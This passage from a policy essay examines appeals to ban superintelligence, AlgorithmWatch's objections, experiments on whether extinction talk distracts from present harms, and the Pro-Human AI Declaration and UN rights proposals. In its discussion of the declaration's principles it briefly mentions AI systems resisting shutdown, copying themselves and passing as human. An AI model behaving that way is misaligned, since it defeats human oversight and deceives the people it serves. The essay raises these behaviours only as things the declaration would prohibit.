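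Ball was more persuasive in that last exchange, because an inspector can see a child working in a factory but may not be able to tell what a half-trained model will become. The replies are stronger on the main point. International nuclear inspectors visit reactors without governing the countries that own them. As long as companies need enormous data centres to train the most capable models, inspectors could start with a fairly short list of buildings and leave everyone else alone. If developers learn to train such models with far fewer chips, that list grows and Ball's worry becomes more pressing.

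Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition about safety troubled him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball. Legislators have since tried to turn the idea into law. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the US Congress.

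Williams, the signatory from New South Wales, addressed the older rights agenda most directly. In her Asia Times essay she wrote that efforts to manage AI had for years focused on algorithmic bias, data privacy and job losses from automation. She considered these efforts important but thought that they "fail to address the systemic risks" of superintelligent agents acting on their own. A rights advocate might reply that this work is far from finished, since the EU's prohibitions have exceptions for the police. Williams did not suggest stopping it, but she treated privacy as a separate and earlier subject, whereas the institute's preamble lists the loss of civil liberties among the consequences of superintelligence.

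## AlgorithmWatch's objection and experiments on distraction

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with offices in Berlin and Zurich, investigates how automated systems treat people. Its staff would not accept that privacy and bias belong to an earlier stage of the debate. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) set out the organisation's position in September 2025, the month of the Global Call. It argues that superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities) get far too much attention, while highly capable models already need to be governed.

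They write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, and they accept that people who are not yet born matter morally. Their paper explains in some detail why a rights organisation might be wary of appeals like the Global Call and the Statement on Superintelligence, which came out a month later. It mentions neither appeal, so it is not a refusal to sign them.

The paper mainly criticises two schools of thought, effective altruism and strong longtermism. Effective altruists try to do good on the basis of evidence and, very often, calculation. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

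### Multiplying a small chance by a vast future

Suppose a surveillance programme wrongs 80 million people, and a campaign would certainly stop it. To be generous to the campaign, count each wrong as if it were a death. A donor could instead spend the same money on research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If humanity survives, perhaps a quadrillion people will live in the future. The expected number of lives that the research saves is the change in probability multiplied by the number of future lives:

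0.000001 × 1,000,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000,000

The research comes out ahead by a billion to 80 million, although it will almost certainly make no difference. If it lowered the chance by one in 100,000, the figure would be ten billion, more than the number of people now alive. Loi and colleagues use a probability of 1%, which would give ten trillion here. If one accepts this method, no present violation can outweigh the risk to future people, because only about eight billion people can be wronged today and the future population can be as large as one cares to imagine.

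A rights-based view rejects the method, whatever the numbers. It treats rights as side-constraints, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for limits on what anyone may do to a person in pursuit of a good result. A judge may not jail an innocent woman to deter a hundred burglaries, or even a thousand. Loi and colleagues add that dignity, in Kant's sense, is not a quantity that grows with the population.

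This is a persuasive reason not to violate rights for the sake of the future, but it covers less than they suggest. Many rights, including privacy, are not absolute, and courts regularly weigh them against public safety. More importantly, longtermists mostly use the sum to decide where to give money and time, and side-constraints, which forbid certain acts, offer little guidance on that. A donor who funds research on extinction instead of a privacy group has not violated anyone's privacy.

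People can worry about extinction without counting quadrillions of future people. In a survey of machine-learning researchers often cited in this debate, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. A 5% chance that all eight billion people alive today would die amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

Loi and colleagues would object to the 5%. They argue that expected utility theory ideally uses observed frequencies, such as the results of coin tosses, whereas forecasts about AGI are personal judgments about something that has never happened. They are right that a decimal point can make a guess look like a measurement. But the theory does not require frequencies. The statistician Leonard Savage based a standard version of it on personal probabilities in 1954, and governments have to act on such judgments whenever they face a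 new technology. A poor estimate is a reason to give a wide range of probabilities, which might still include alarming ones.

### Inevitable machines and a longer route to collapse

The objection about technological determinism concerns people who treat superintelligence as certain to arrive. Loi and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said he was confident the company knew how to build AGI. They also quote the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that AI's effective cognitive labour was growing more than twentyfold a year. Loi and colleagues argue that such forecasts present a choice as a given, so the public debates how to align superintelligence with human values and nobody asks which AI systems people want or who should develop them.

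AlgorithmWatch has a point about the consequences of AI forecasts. If everyone expects AI to deliver fusion power, for example, the energy and water that data centres use today can look like a temporary nuisance. But it is unfair to call MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast a non-evidence-based assumption. They argued from trends in computing and training, which can be disputed, and said what would have to stop for business to continue as usual.

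The three describe, under the heading of neutrality, how attention moves towards outcomes that nearly everyone agrees are bad, such as human extinction. Police cameras and automated benefit checks, by contrast, would have plenty of defenders in a parliamentary debate. A campaign that sticks to the agreed dangers looks impartial and avoids harder political questions, including who gains from a system and who loses.

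Loi and colleagues then propose their own route to catastrophe, in which rights violations erode democracy, coordination fails as a result, and societies can no longer deal with existential threats. One could imagine a government that uses face recognition to identify journalists' sources. Officials would stop talking to the press, so an accident at a virus laboratory would stay secret for a month. Other governments would no longer believe what this one told them about its laboratories or its AI projects, and treaty talks on both would collapse.

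They call this chain about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilisation as AI misalignment, and complain that longtermists give it far less attention. They concede that the argument needs empirical research, but "comparably plausible" is already a probability judgment about something unprecedented, which they object to in other people's work. If each of the three steps had a one in three chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 4% chance of happening. That would be a very serious risk, but nobody knows whether one in three is even roughly right.

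The chain from surveillance to extinction also changes the argument against surveillance. A longtermist who accepted this chain should start funding privacy groups, because surveillance would raise the risk of extinction. But surveillance would then be wrong because of what it leads to, while a rights advocate thinks it is wrong anyway. The chain is still useful for a campaign that wants both groups, because each could support a surveillance ban for its own reasons. The Statement's preamble describes the opposite direction, in which superintelligence leads to lost liberty.

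### Which objections apply to a mixed harm list

Most of AlgorithmWatch's philosophical objections do not apply to the Global Call or the Statement. Their signatories do not multiply probabilities by future populations, and a person can sign either text while rejecting longtermism. The objection about determinism fails against the Statement in particular, because a call to prohibit superintelligence makes sense only if people can decide not to build it.

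Another of the paper's arguments fails for a similar reason. Loi and colleagues say existential risk is a convenient subject for AI companies because either AI stays under control and profits are safe, or it escapes and profits no longer matter. That may be true for a company that funds some safety research and carries on as before, but a ban on the product the leading companies are racing to build would not be convenient for them. Nor would the Global Call's behavioural red lines, which the organisers admit current developers probably could not meet.

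AlgorithmWatch's point about neutrality holds up much better. Mass surveillance dropped out of the Global Call's six risk domains without any calculation about future generations. Looking for dangers that nobody defends was probably enough to exclude it, and that approach tends to exclude any harm that a powerful government wants to keep committing.

The complaint that some risks are easier to model than others also still holds. Segerie suggested a tolerable yearly chance of catastrophe for regulators, but surveillance has no obvious equivalent. Nobody would set an acceptable number of protesters for the police to wrongly identify, in the way a safety engineer can work towards one disaster in 10,000 years.

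Loi and colleagues' remaining points concern money and access. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety research, and they name the Future of Life Institute as another influential organisation. They describe how an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

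These facts show that people worried about catastrophe had money and good connections, but not that rights groups lost either. The $336 million comes from a 2023 overview, so it is out of date, and some of the donors might never have paid for a lawsuit about face recognition. Katz's placement shows access to Senator Heinrich, but Loi and colleagues do not identify a rights bill that he dropped as a result. Even so, a rights organisation can ask who wrote an appeal and who paid for the campaign without first proving a loss. AlgorithmWatch wants people affected by AI systems to help set priorities, and adding surveillance to a finished list does not give them that role.

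### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Critics made the charge of distraction well before either appeal. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, cited in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That November, civil society participants at the British government's AI safety summit asked for regulation that put well-established harms first. In CDT's *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), they pointed to software that influences workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric systems in migration, security and schools.

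The charge could mean that people who read about extinction stop worrying about biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first study had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

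The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

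The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the existential headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
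| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three of them would look significant by chance.

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently make immediate harms seem less serious, and in the first study they made AI seem more capable of causing those harms too. In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

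The figure of −0.42 is the exception. People in the second study who read about extinction thought that immediate harms would have a smaller impact, as the critics predicted. The result narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051), and in the larger third study the change was slightly positive. The average of the two is a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real. But the third study was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and used a slightly different procedure.

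That procedure may have made distraction harder to detect. In the third study everyone rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, so the researchers reminded each participant about present harms before asking how bad they were. Outside a survey, someone who has just read an article on extinction gets no such reminder, and may not think about biased software even if they would call it a serious problem when asked.

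No group read a mixed list of existential and immediate headlines. The researchers single out bias, misinformation and job losses, but not surveillance, as the most pressing harms. They also measured support for a petition on responsible AI, which is closer to joining an appeal than the three ratings are, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments directly since then. Hoes was careful about them, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and concludes from the study that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were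 human, gives a better reading, which is that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Budgets, laws and coalitions

People can worry more about one AI risk without worrying less about others. But if a foundation has $10 million for work on AI and gives $7 million to research on loss of control, it has $3 million left for everything else, even if its directors are as worried about surveillance as before. Alarm about extinction may also attract new donors, in which case other work doesn't have to lose funding. A survey of newspaper readers can't show whether rights groups lose money. That would require comparing what funders gave them with what they would have given otherwise.

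Legislators have limited time too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They report that critics say proposals such as California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill on catastrophic harms from advanced models, turned American policy towards speculative threats. They also note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. These are good examples of influence, but they don't show that existential risk displaced other concerns.

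The EU is an awkward example for the critics, because months after von der Leyen's speech its legislators still aimed the AI Act's outright bans mainly at harms to rights. They settled for weaker bans on biometric surveillance than the Parliament had wanted, but police interest in the technology seems a likelier reason than talk of extinction, though both may have contributed.

Willingness to join is even further from what Hoes and Gilardi measured. Their participants answered questions privately as individuals, whereas a rights organisation has to consider its members, its funders and whom it will be seen with. AlgorithmWatch could accept all of the experiments' results and keep its position, because it already agrees that people should care about both kinds of risk. It objects to how others rank those risks and to who does the ranking.

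Some evidence comes from a march in London in February 2026, organised by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and a new group called Pull the Plug. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, while others talked about corporate power, and many of the marchers were worried about data centres or the theft of artists' work. Frieda Lurken, a founder of Pull the Plug, said that the two sides' concerns "don't have to be played out against each other".

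So a mixed protest can attract people who would probably not march against extinction alone. But human rights lawyers may respond differently from illustrators and environmentalists, and joining a march for an afternoon is a much smaller commitment than signing a text as an organisation.

### Longer lists of harms

Several researchers have tested which AI harms move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Statement's release. They wrote 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

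A British trial had a similar result. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act on different AI harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. These scores seem to be relative to the top item, not percentages of people willing to act. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

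Neither result shows that an appeal should leave out extinction. Both studies compare harms with one another, and making people choose between messages cannot show whether two of them work better together. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality. A list with both might therefore reach both groups, provided that neither is put off by the other's item.

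Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of mixing present problems with future risks. The research firm presented both to American conservatives, who were then "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation, though they preferred specific measures to regulation in general. But no similar group heard about only one kind of harm, so the result doesn't show whether the combination made the difference.

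None of these AI studies compared a short list of harms with a longer one, but Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar did so for drug advertisements. In experiments published in 2017, they found that people judged a drug's side effects to be less severe overall when an advertisement listed minor ones alongside the serious ones. People seem to average the items instead of adding them up. If a reader rates the seriousness of extinction at 10 and mass unemployment at 4, the average is 7, so the longer list is less alarming than extinction alone.

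The same could happen to the Global Call, whose list of dangers runs from engineered pandemics to unemployment. But rights advocates, whom the campaign hopes to recruit, see surveillance and lost liberty as serious harms, so including them need not lower the list's average severity in their eyes. It might for an engineer who thinks only extinction matters.

Potential signatories probably read a list of harms differently from consumers. A patient forms a general impression of a drug, but an organisation's lawyer checks an appeal for items the board can't accept. Each added harm therefore gives an organisation another reason to sign, but also another possible reason to refuse. Researchers could usefully test this by showing staff at rights organisations the same demand with different lists of harms (surveillance alone, extinction alone, or both) and asking whether they would recommend signing.

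## The Pro-Human AI Declaration: rights among the demands

In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which covers far more harms than its October Statement on Superintelligence and makes demands about most of them. The October statement mentioned civil liberties in its preamble but called only for a ban on superintelligence. The declaration's preamble also mentions civil liberties and privacy, but 33 principles follow, several of them about free speech, personal data or AI systems that pass as human. A privacy lawyer who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still support some of these principles.

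### Who was in the room

The drafters held several workshops, then met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026 to ratify the declaration. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reported that about 90 people came and learned who the other guests were only when they walked in. Institute co-founder Max Tegmark had invited the attendees who spoke to Nguyen. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the drafting. The institute wrote the preamble.

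The institute deliberately kept AI companies out of the meeting. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its futures programme, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to take over such meetings because of their size and money. When the institute held a similar exercise at Asilomar in California in 2017, supporters of the resulting 23 principles included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis.

Even the least popular position in the declaration won the approval of 94% of those present, which is remarkable for a group that included both Bannon's former correspondent and the head of the Progressive Democrats of America. But the institute had chosen the guests, and a text that nearly everyone in such a mixed group accepts has probably lost the points that would have divided them.

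The website for the New Orleans meeting carries a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and lists 100 people. Twelve worked for the institute and six for Worldview Studio, which helped run the event. Of the other 82, three came from organisations that mainly defend rights: Ranya Ahmed, head of analytics at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU); Calli Schroeder, who directs the AI and human rights programme at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC); and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, which takes legal action over harms from technology, could be counted as a fourth.

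### The 33 principles

| Heading | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Human power to override AI; an off-switch; no race to superintelligence |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no bailouts; democratic support for major changes to work and society |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploitation of children; tests of chatbots before release; labels on AI content |
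| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; freedom of speech; control over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

Some principles, such as the labelling rule, are ones a legislator could copy almost unchanged, while others, such as the one that AI development should solve "real problems", are hopes. The drafters set no deadline. In the PDF version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so an endorsement is weak evidence of support for any particular one, much as a signature on the Global Call is for its examples.

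### Surveillance, without the word

The Pro-Human AI Declaration does not use the word "surveillance". Three of its principles, listed under human agency and liberty, come closest to the subject. A good test of them is the case of an interior ministry that uses cameras and a language model to keep notes on protesters.

Under the liberty principle, AI must not curtail individual liberty, speech, religious practice or association. The ministry's system arguably violates this principle because people who know that it records who attends protests may stay at home, though the ministry would reply that it has never stopped anyone from marching.

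The data principle is more concrete. People should be able to see, correct and delete their personal data in active systems and AI training sets, along with "derived inferences", the conclusions a system draws about them. A protester could ask for the ministry's note about her and have it erased. This would be a strong right, but she would first have to find out that the note exists, and police forces usually have legal grounds to refuse such requests. The Pro-Human AI Declaration does not say whether the police would have to comply. The right also protects people one at a time, after the ministry has collected their data, whereas a ban on mass surveillance would stop the collection.

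The third principle, on psychological privacy, forbids AI to exploit data about the mental or emotional states of "users", so it does not cover a traveller whose face a border camera scans for signs of nervousness.

Even with these gaps, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would require the ministry to explain itself, which the October statement would not. Ekō, which collected signatures for the October statement, also runs a public petition for the declaration and tells supporters that AI is "being used to spy on our every waking moment". The declaration offers people who sign for that reason data rights and a general promise of liberty, but it does not ban the spying.

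### Posing as human, copying itself and superintelligence

Two principles deal with AI that passes as human. The first requires companies to label AI-generated content that people could reasonably mistake for human work. The second requires an AI system to identify itself as artificial and never claim to be a professional or to have experiences it lacks. A customer service bot that calls itself Anna and describes its weekend would break the second. These rules are stricter than the Global Call's example, which only bars systems from letting users believe they are dealing with a human.

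A company could clone an actor's voice and still satisfy both principles by labelling the recording as AI. This gap is surprising in a text endorsed by SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, whose members went on strike in 2023 partly over digital replicas. The deletion right might apply if a voice counts as personal data, but the Pro-Human AI Declaration does not say whether it does. It also does not mention sexual deepfakes, although Kate McCarthy of the Women's Media Center wrote in her biography for the meeting that deepfakes and "nudify" tools were among the reasons for her interest in AI.

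On self-replication, the declaration is stricter than the Global Call in one way and looser in another. It bars developers from designing AI systems that can self-replicate, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It makes no exception for authorised copying, so a system that could copy itself only with its operator's permission would still break the rule. But the rule applies to design, so a developer whose model learned to copy itself by accident could say that nobody had designed it to. The Global Call's example covers any system with the ability.

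The superintelligence principle repeats the October demand with one small change. The institute had previously wanted scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", but the declaration asks for consensus that it "can be done" that way. Read literally, the new wording would let development go ahead if scientists agreed that a careful laboratory could build a safe superintelligence, even if they didn't trust the actual laboratories to do so. The drafters may not have intended this. Public buy-in remains a separate condition.

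### What the drafters left out

The principles do not mention mass surveillance, social scoring or discrimination. They also do not use the phrase "human rights", so NBC News was generous to describe the text as a declaration of human rights for the AI age in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*.

The declaration also omits some of the best-known catastrophic harms. It does not contain the word "extinction", which appears in the October statement, or mention engineered pandemics, which appear in the Global Call. Its line about weapons of mass destruction covers AI systems that control such weapons, so a chatbot that helped a student alter a virus would not break it, though an executive might face prosecution under the principle on "catastrophic harm". The declaration does not mention autonomous weapons other than those of mass destruction,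 even though Joe Allen, the former War Room correspondent, told Nguyen that participants had quickly agreed that AI alone should not run lethal weapons.

Many of these omissions involve governments, armies or lone criminals, while the declaration is mostly about companies. Its principles on monopolies, addictive chatbots, liability and bailouts all restrain the technology industry, which unions, parents and churches can oppose together. It hardly mentions police forces or intelligence agencies. Rights advocates have plenty of complaints about companies, but a large part of their work on AI, from San Francisco's face-recognition ban onwards, has been about the state.

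### Unions, parents, churches and rights groups

More than 40 organisations endorsed the declaration at launch. Its website later listed about 310, at least 14 of them twice. Many of the later signatories are tiny, including a travel agent, a sports photographer and a Norwegian school, so percentages of the list would not mean much. Sorting the better-known organisations by their main work is more useful.

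| Group | At least | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unions and their institutes | 3 | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute |
| Child safety | 8 | Parents RISE!, Heat Initiative, Blessed Mother Family Foundation |
| Faith | 8 | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association, Faith Matters |
| AI safety | 20 | ControlAI, PauseAI, French Center for AI Safety |
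| Rights | 2 | Center for AI and Digital Policy, Tech Justice Law |

Five more organisations are close to the rights group: Protect Democracy, Common Cause and its California branch, Public Citizen, and Demand Progress Education Fund, whose sister organisation campaigns against government surveillance. Including them would bring the group to only seven.

The ACLU, EPIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Access Now are not on the list, although the ACLU and EPIC both had staff listed for New Orleans. None of the nine large rights organisations missing from the Global Call's list endorsed the declaration.

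This time the organisers had clearly reached two of the missing civil liberties groups, the ACLU and EPIC, before publication, so lack of contact cannot explain their absence. Their absence does not necessarily mean that they heard the proposals and rejected them, because large institutions are slow to sign things. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had two people listed for the meeting and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints had one, and neither endorsed the text.

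Unions and parents' groups sometimes do rights work too. Weingarten told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, about an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. The agreement is a gain for privacy, but a teachers' union exists to represent teachers, so its endorsement does not show what people who fight police databases think of the declaration.

The launch publicity made the coalition look slightly broader than it was. The Verge at first named the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, as a signatory because the institute had said so. It later corrected the name to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

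The more telling individual endorsers include Darío Maestro, legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which fights police surveillance in New York, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app. In 2023 interviews, Whittaker dismissed warnings about machines taking over as a distraction from the companies that control AI, but three years later she endorsed a text that includes a ban on superintelligence. She is probably the best example of a privacy advocate whom a broader list of demands helped bring in, although the principles on corporate power match her earlier argument so well that she may have signed because of those and tolerated the rest.

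### A poll that 80% could hardly fail

The institute published a poll with the declaration. Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, and asked them to choose between two visions of AI, which the Future of Life Institute summarises as follows:

- **Statement A:** AI serves people and does not replace them. Humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships have protection, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for the harm they cause.
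- **Statement B:** AI progress moves fast and avoids heavy rules. Safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

Statement A won by 80% to 10%. It got 89% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% among Trump voters.

Sampling error is far too small to explain a lead of 70 points. The margin of error is 4.7 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of this size, so after weighting the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 435 people.

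The wording is a bigger problem. Statement A combines at least six attractive things and mentions no drawbacks, while Statement B offers speed without giving a reason to want it. A voter who wanted strong privacy rights and had no view on monopolies would choose A, and so would one who cared only about children. A fairer question would include a drawback for each option. For example, it could ask whether powerful AI should need a government licence, even if that delayed new medicines and helped Chinese companies catch up, or should be released after a company's own tests, even if some products hurt people.

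Other questions in the same poll gave the opposing side a little more of an argument. When the alternative to child protection was letting AI serve as a tutor, coach or companion without strict limits, 73% chose protection and 15% chose the alternative. On monopolies, 69% rejected the argument that policy should not punish size and 16% accepted it. Opposition to regulation was higher on these questions but still small. The public probably does want regulation by a wide margin, though 80 to 10 overstates it.

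The poll provides little evidence about rights in particular. The institute says it asked about principles from all five headings, but its summary gives no separate result for any principle under human agency and liberty. Privacy appears only as one part of Statement A. The press release's ranking also does not match the institute's poll report. In the release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) calls human control the most popular principle, at 83%, followed by protecting children at 77%. In the poll report, 85% wanted humans to be able to override AI, and 78% wanted AI to identify itself as artificial.

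### Objections from outside and strains within

Most of the public criticism came from the technology industry and the White House, and much of it targeted the declaration's backers. At the launch, Dawn reported that major figures in both had accused the institute of "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and let China get ahead. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called Humans First, an advocacy group that endorsed the declaration, "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

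The objection about China has some force against the superintelligence ban and the review of highly autonomous systems before development, since both could delay American laboratories while Chinese ones continued. It is much weaker against labels, data rights or tests of chatbots for suicide risk, which would cost a company some money but hardly decide a race between countries. Supporters mostly replied by citing public opinion. Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America was optimistic, telling Nguyen that he could not foresee political opposition from the left or the right. Allen compared AI to poison in the water supply, which people of any party would oppose.

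Sacks's word "censorship" is exaggerated, but there is a real conflict between child safety and civil liberties. Humans First lobbied for a Florida bill to stop children from having accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's consent. Spitfire News reported that the bill's opponents included people who object to age verification and digital IDs. To apply such a rule, a company has to find out which users are children. The reliable ways of doing that involve checking adults too, so a man who wanted to discuss his depression with a chatbot might first have to upload his driving licence.

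The declaration includes both child protection and control over personal data, without specifying which should take priority when they conflict. The same conflict came up over the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress that the ACLU and the EFF have opposed as a threat to free speech. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of that act. Garcia's foundation endorsed the declaration. This disagreement may have kept some civil liberties groups from endorsing it, although none appears to have given that as a reason.

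The Project Liberty Institute said in a note attached to its endorsement that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Its president, Tomicah Tillemann, later co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition with Anthony Aguirre and others. The new coalition has more than 50 member organisations and five areas of work, including AI policy, markets and cooperation among middle powers. None of the five is specifically about surveillance or civil liberties.

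The institute did support a rights cause that its own text had left out. By 7 May 2026, it had signed a letter to Congress on workers and AI that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute helped to lead. The letter, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), warns that employers' use of AI may expose workers to discrimination and jeopardise their rights. The institute joined the unions' campaign after they had joined its own, which is a better sign of a working alliance than a shared list of signatures.

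In September 2026, the institute organised a "Pro-Human Assembly". Before the event, Curi named speakers including Weingarten, Garcia, Bannon, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act. None of the speakers she named came from a civil liberties organisation.

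## The red lines that rights groups took to the UN in July 2026

Access Now and ARTICLE 19 belong to a coalition that asked the United Nations for AI red lines in 2026, though neither group is on the Global Call's list of organisations or the Pro-Human AI Declaration's. The occasion was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly had created it by consensus so that governments, companies, academics and campaigners could discuss AI in one place, but they could not adopt binding rules there. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, were responsible for summarising the discussion. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

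Human rights was one of the four themes, so campaigners could speak at an official session. The speakers included Franco Giandana Gigena, who delivered Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026), and Zach Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), who published his remarks as *Human Rights and AI Governance* (2026).

Governments disagreed about whether human rights belonged in the UN discussions. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, reports that the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did the statements by Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars thought that access to AI technology was the only recurring theme on which governments might commit to something.

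UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more encouraging. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists his four priorities as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. IISD, a sustainable development institute that reports on UN meetings, lists "red lines" instead of human rights. Guterres probably presented human rights and red lines as one subject, which is also how the rights groups saw them.

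### The proposals, item by item

The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) has 25 members, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19, ICNL and Global Partners Digital, a British organisation that works on human rights in digital policy. In its submission of 7 May, the coalition strongly advised the Dialogue to recommend red lines against AI practices that do not comply with human rights law, but it did not list any. It referred the UN to work by the General Assembly, the UN human rights office and national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies best known for testing models for dangerous abilities. Yet the submission also complained of a narrow focus on "AI safety" at past summits and asked for attention to harms people already suffer, "rather than hypothetical future risks".

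The coalition's members were more specific when they wrote or spoke for themselves. In Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), published three days before the meeting, the organisation names four candidates for prohibition:

- biometric mass surveillance;
- social scoring;
- predictive policing;
- systems designed to manipulate behaviour or exploit people's vulnerabilities.

It reserves red lines for harms inherent in a system's purpose, not harms that better design or oversight could reduce. Under this definition, social scoring warrants a ban even if it is accurate, but a benefits algorithm that makes too many mistakes only needs fixing.

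Access Now's statement asked for binding legal standards on digital surveillance technology, and for a halt to the development and use of AI tools that facilitate violations of human rights law or humanitarian law (the law of war). The first demand is for regulation, so some surveillance could presumably continue under it. The statement did not use the phrase "red lines".

CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* summarises a joint July statement by the two networks, the first of which is a coalition of 45 organisations from the Global South. The statement asks for a global moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk systems, such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. Governments can lift a moratorium once they are satisfied with the safeguards, so for social scoring this is weaker than UNESCO's 2021 sentence,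 which has no provision for being lifted. But in its own submission of 7 May, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the forum also endorsed the UN human rights office's call to prohibit applications that are inherently incompatible with human rights law.

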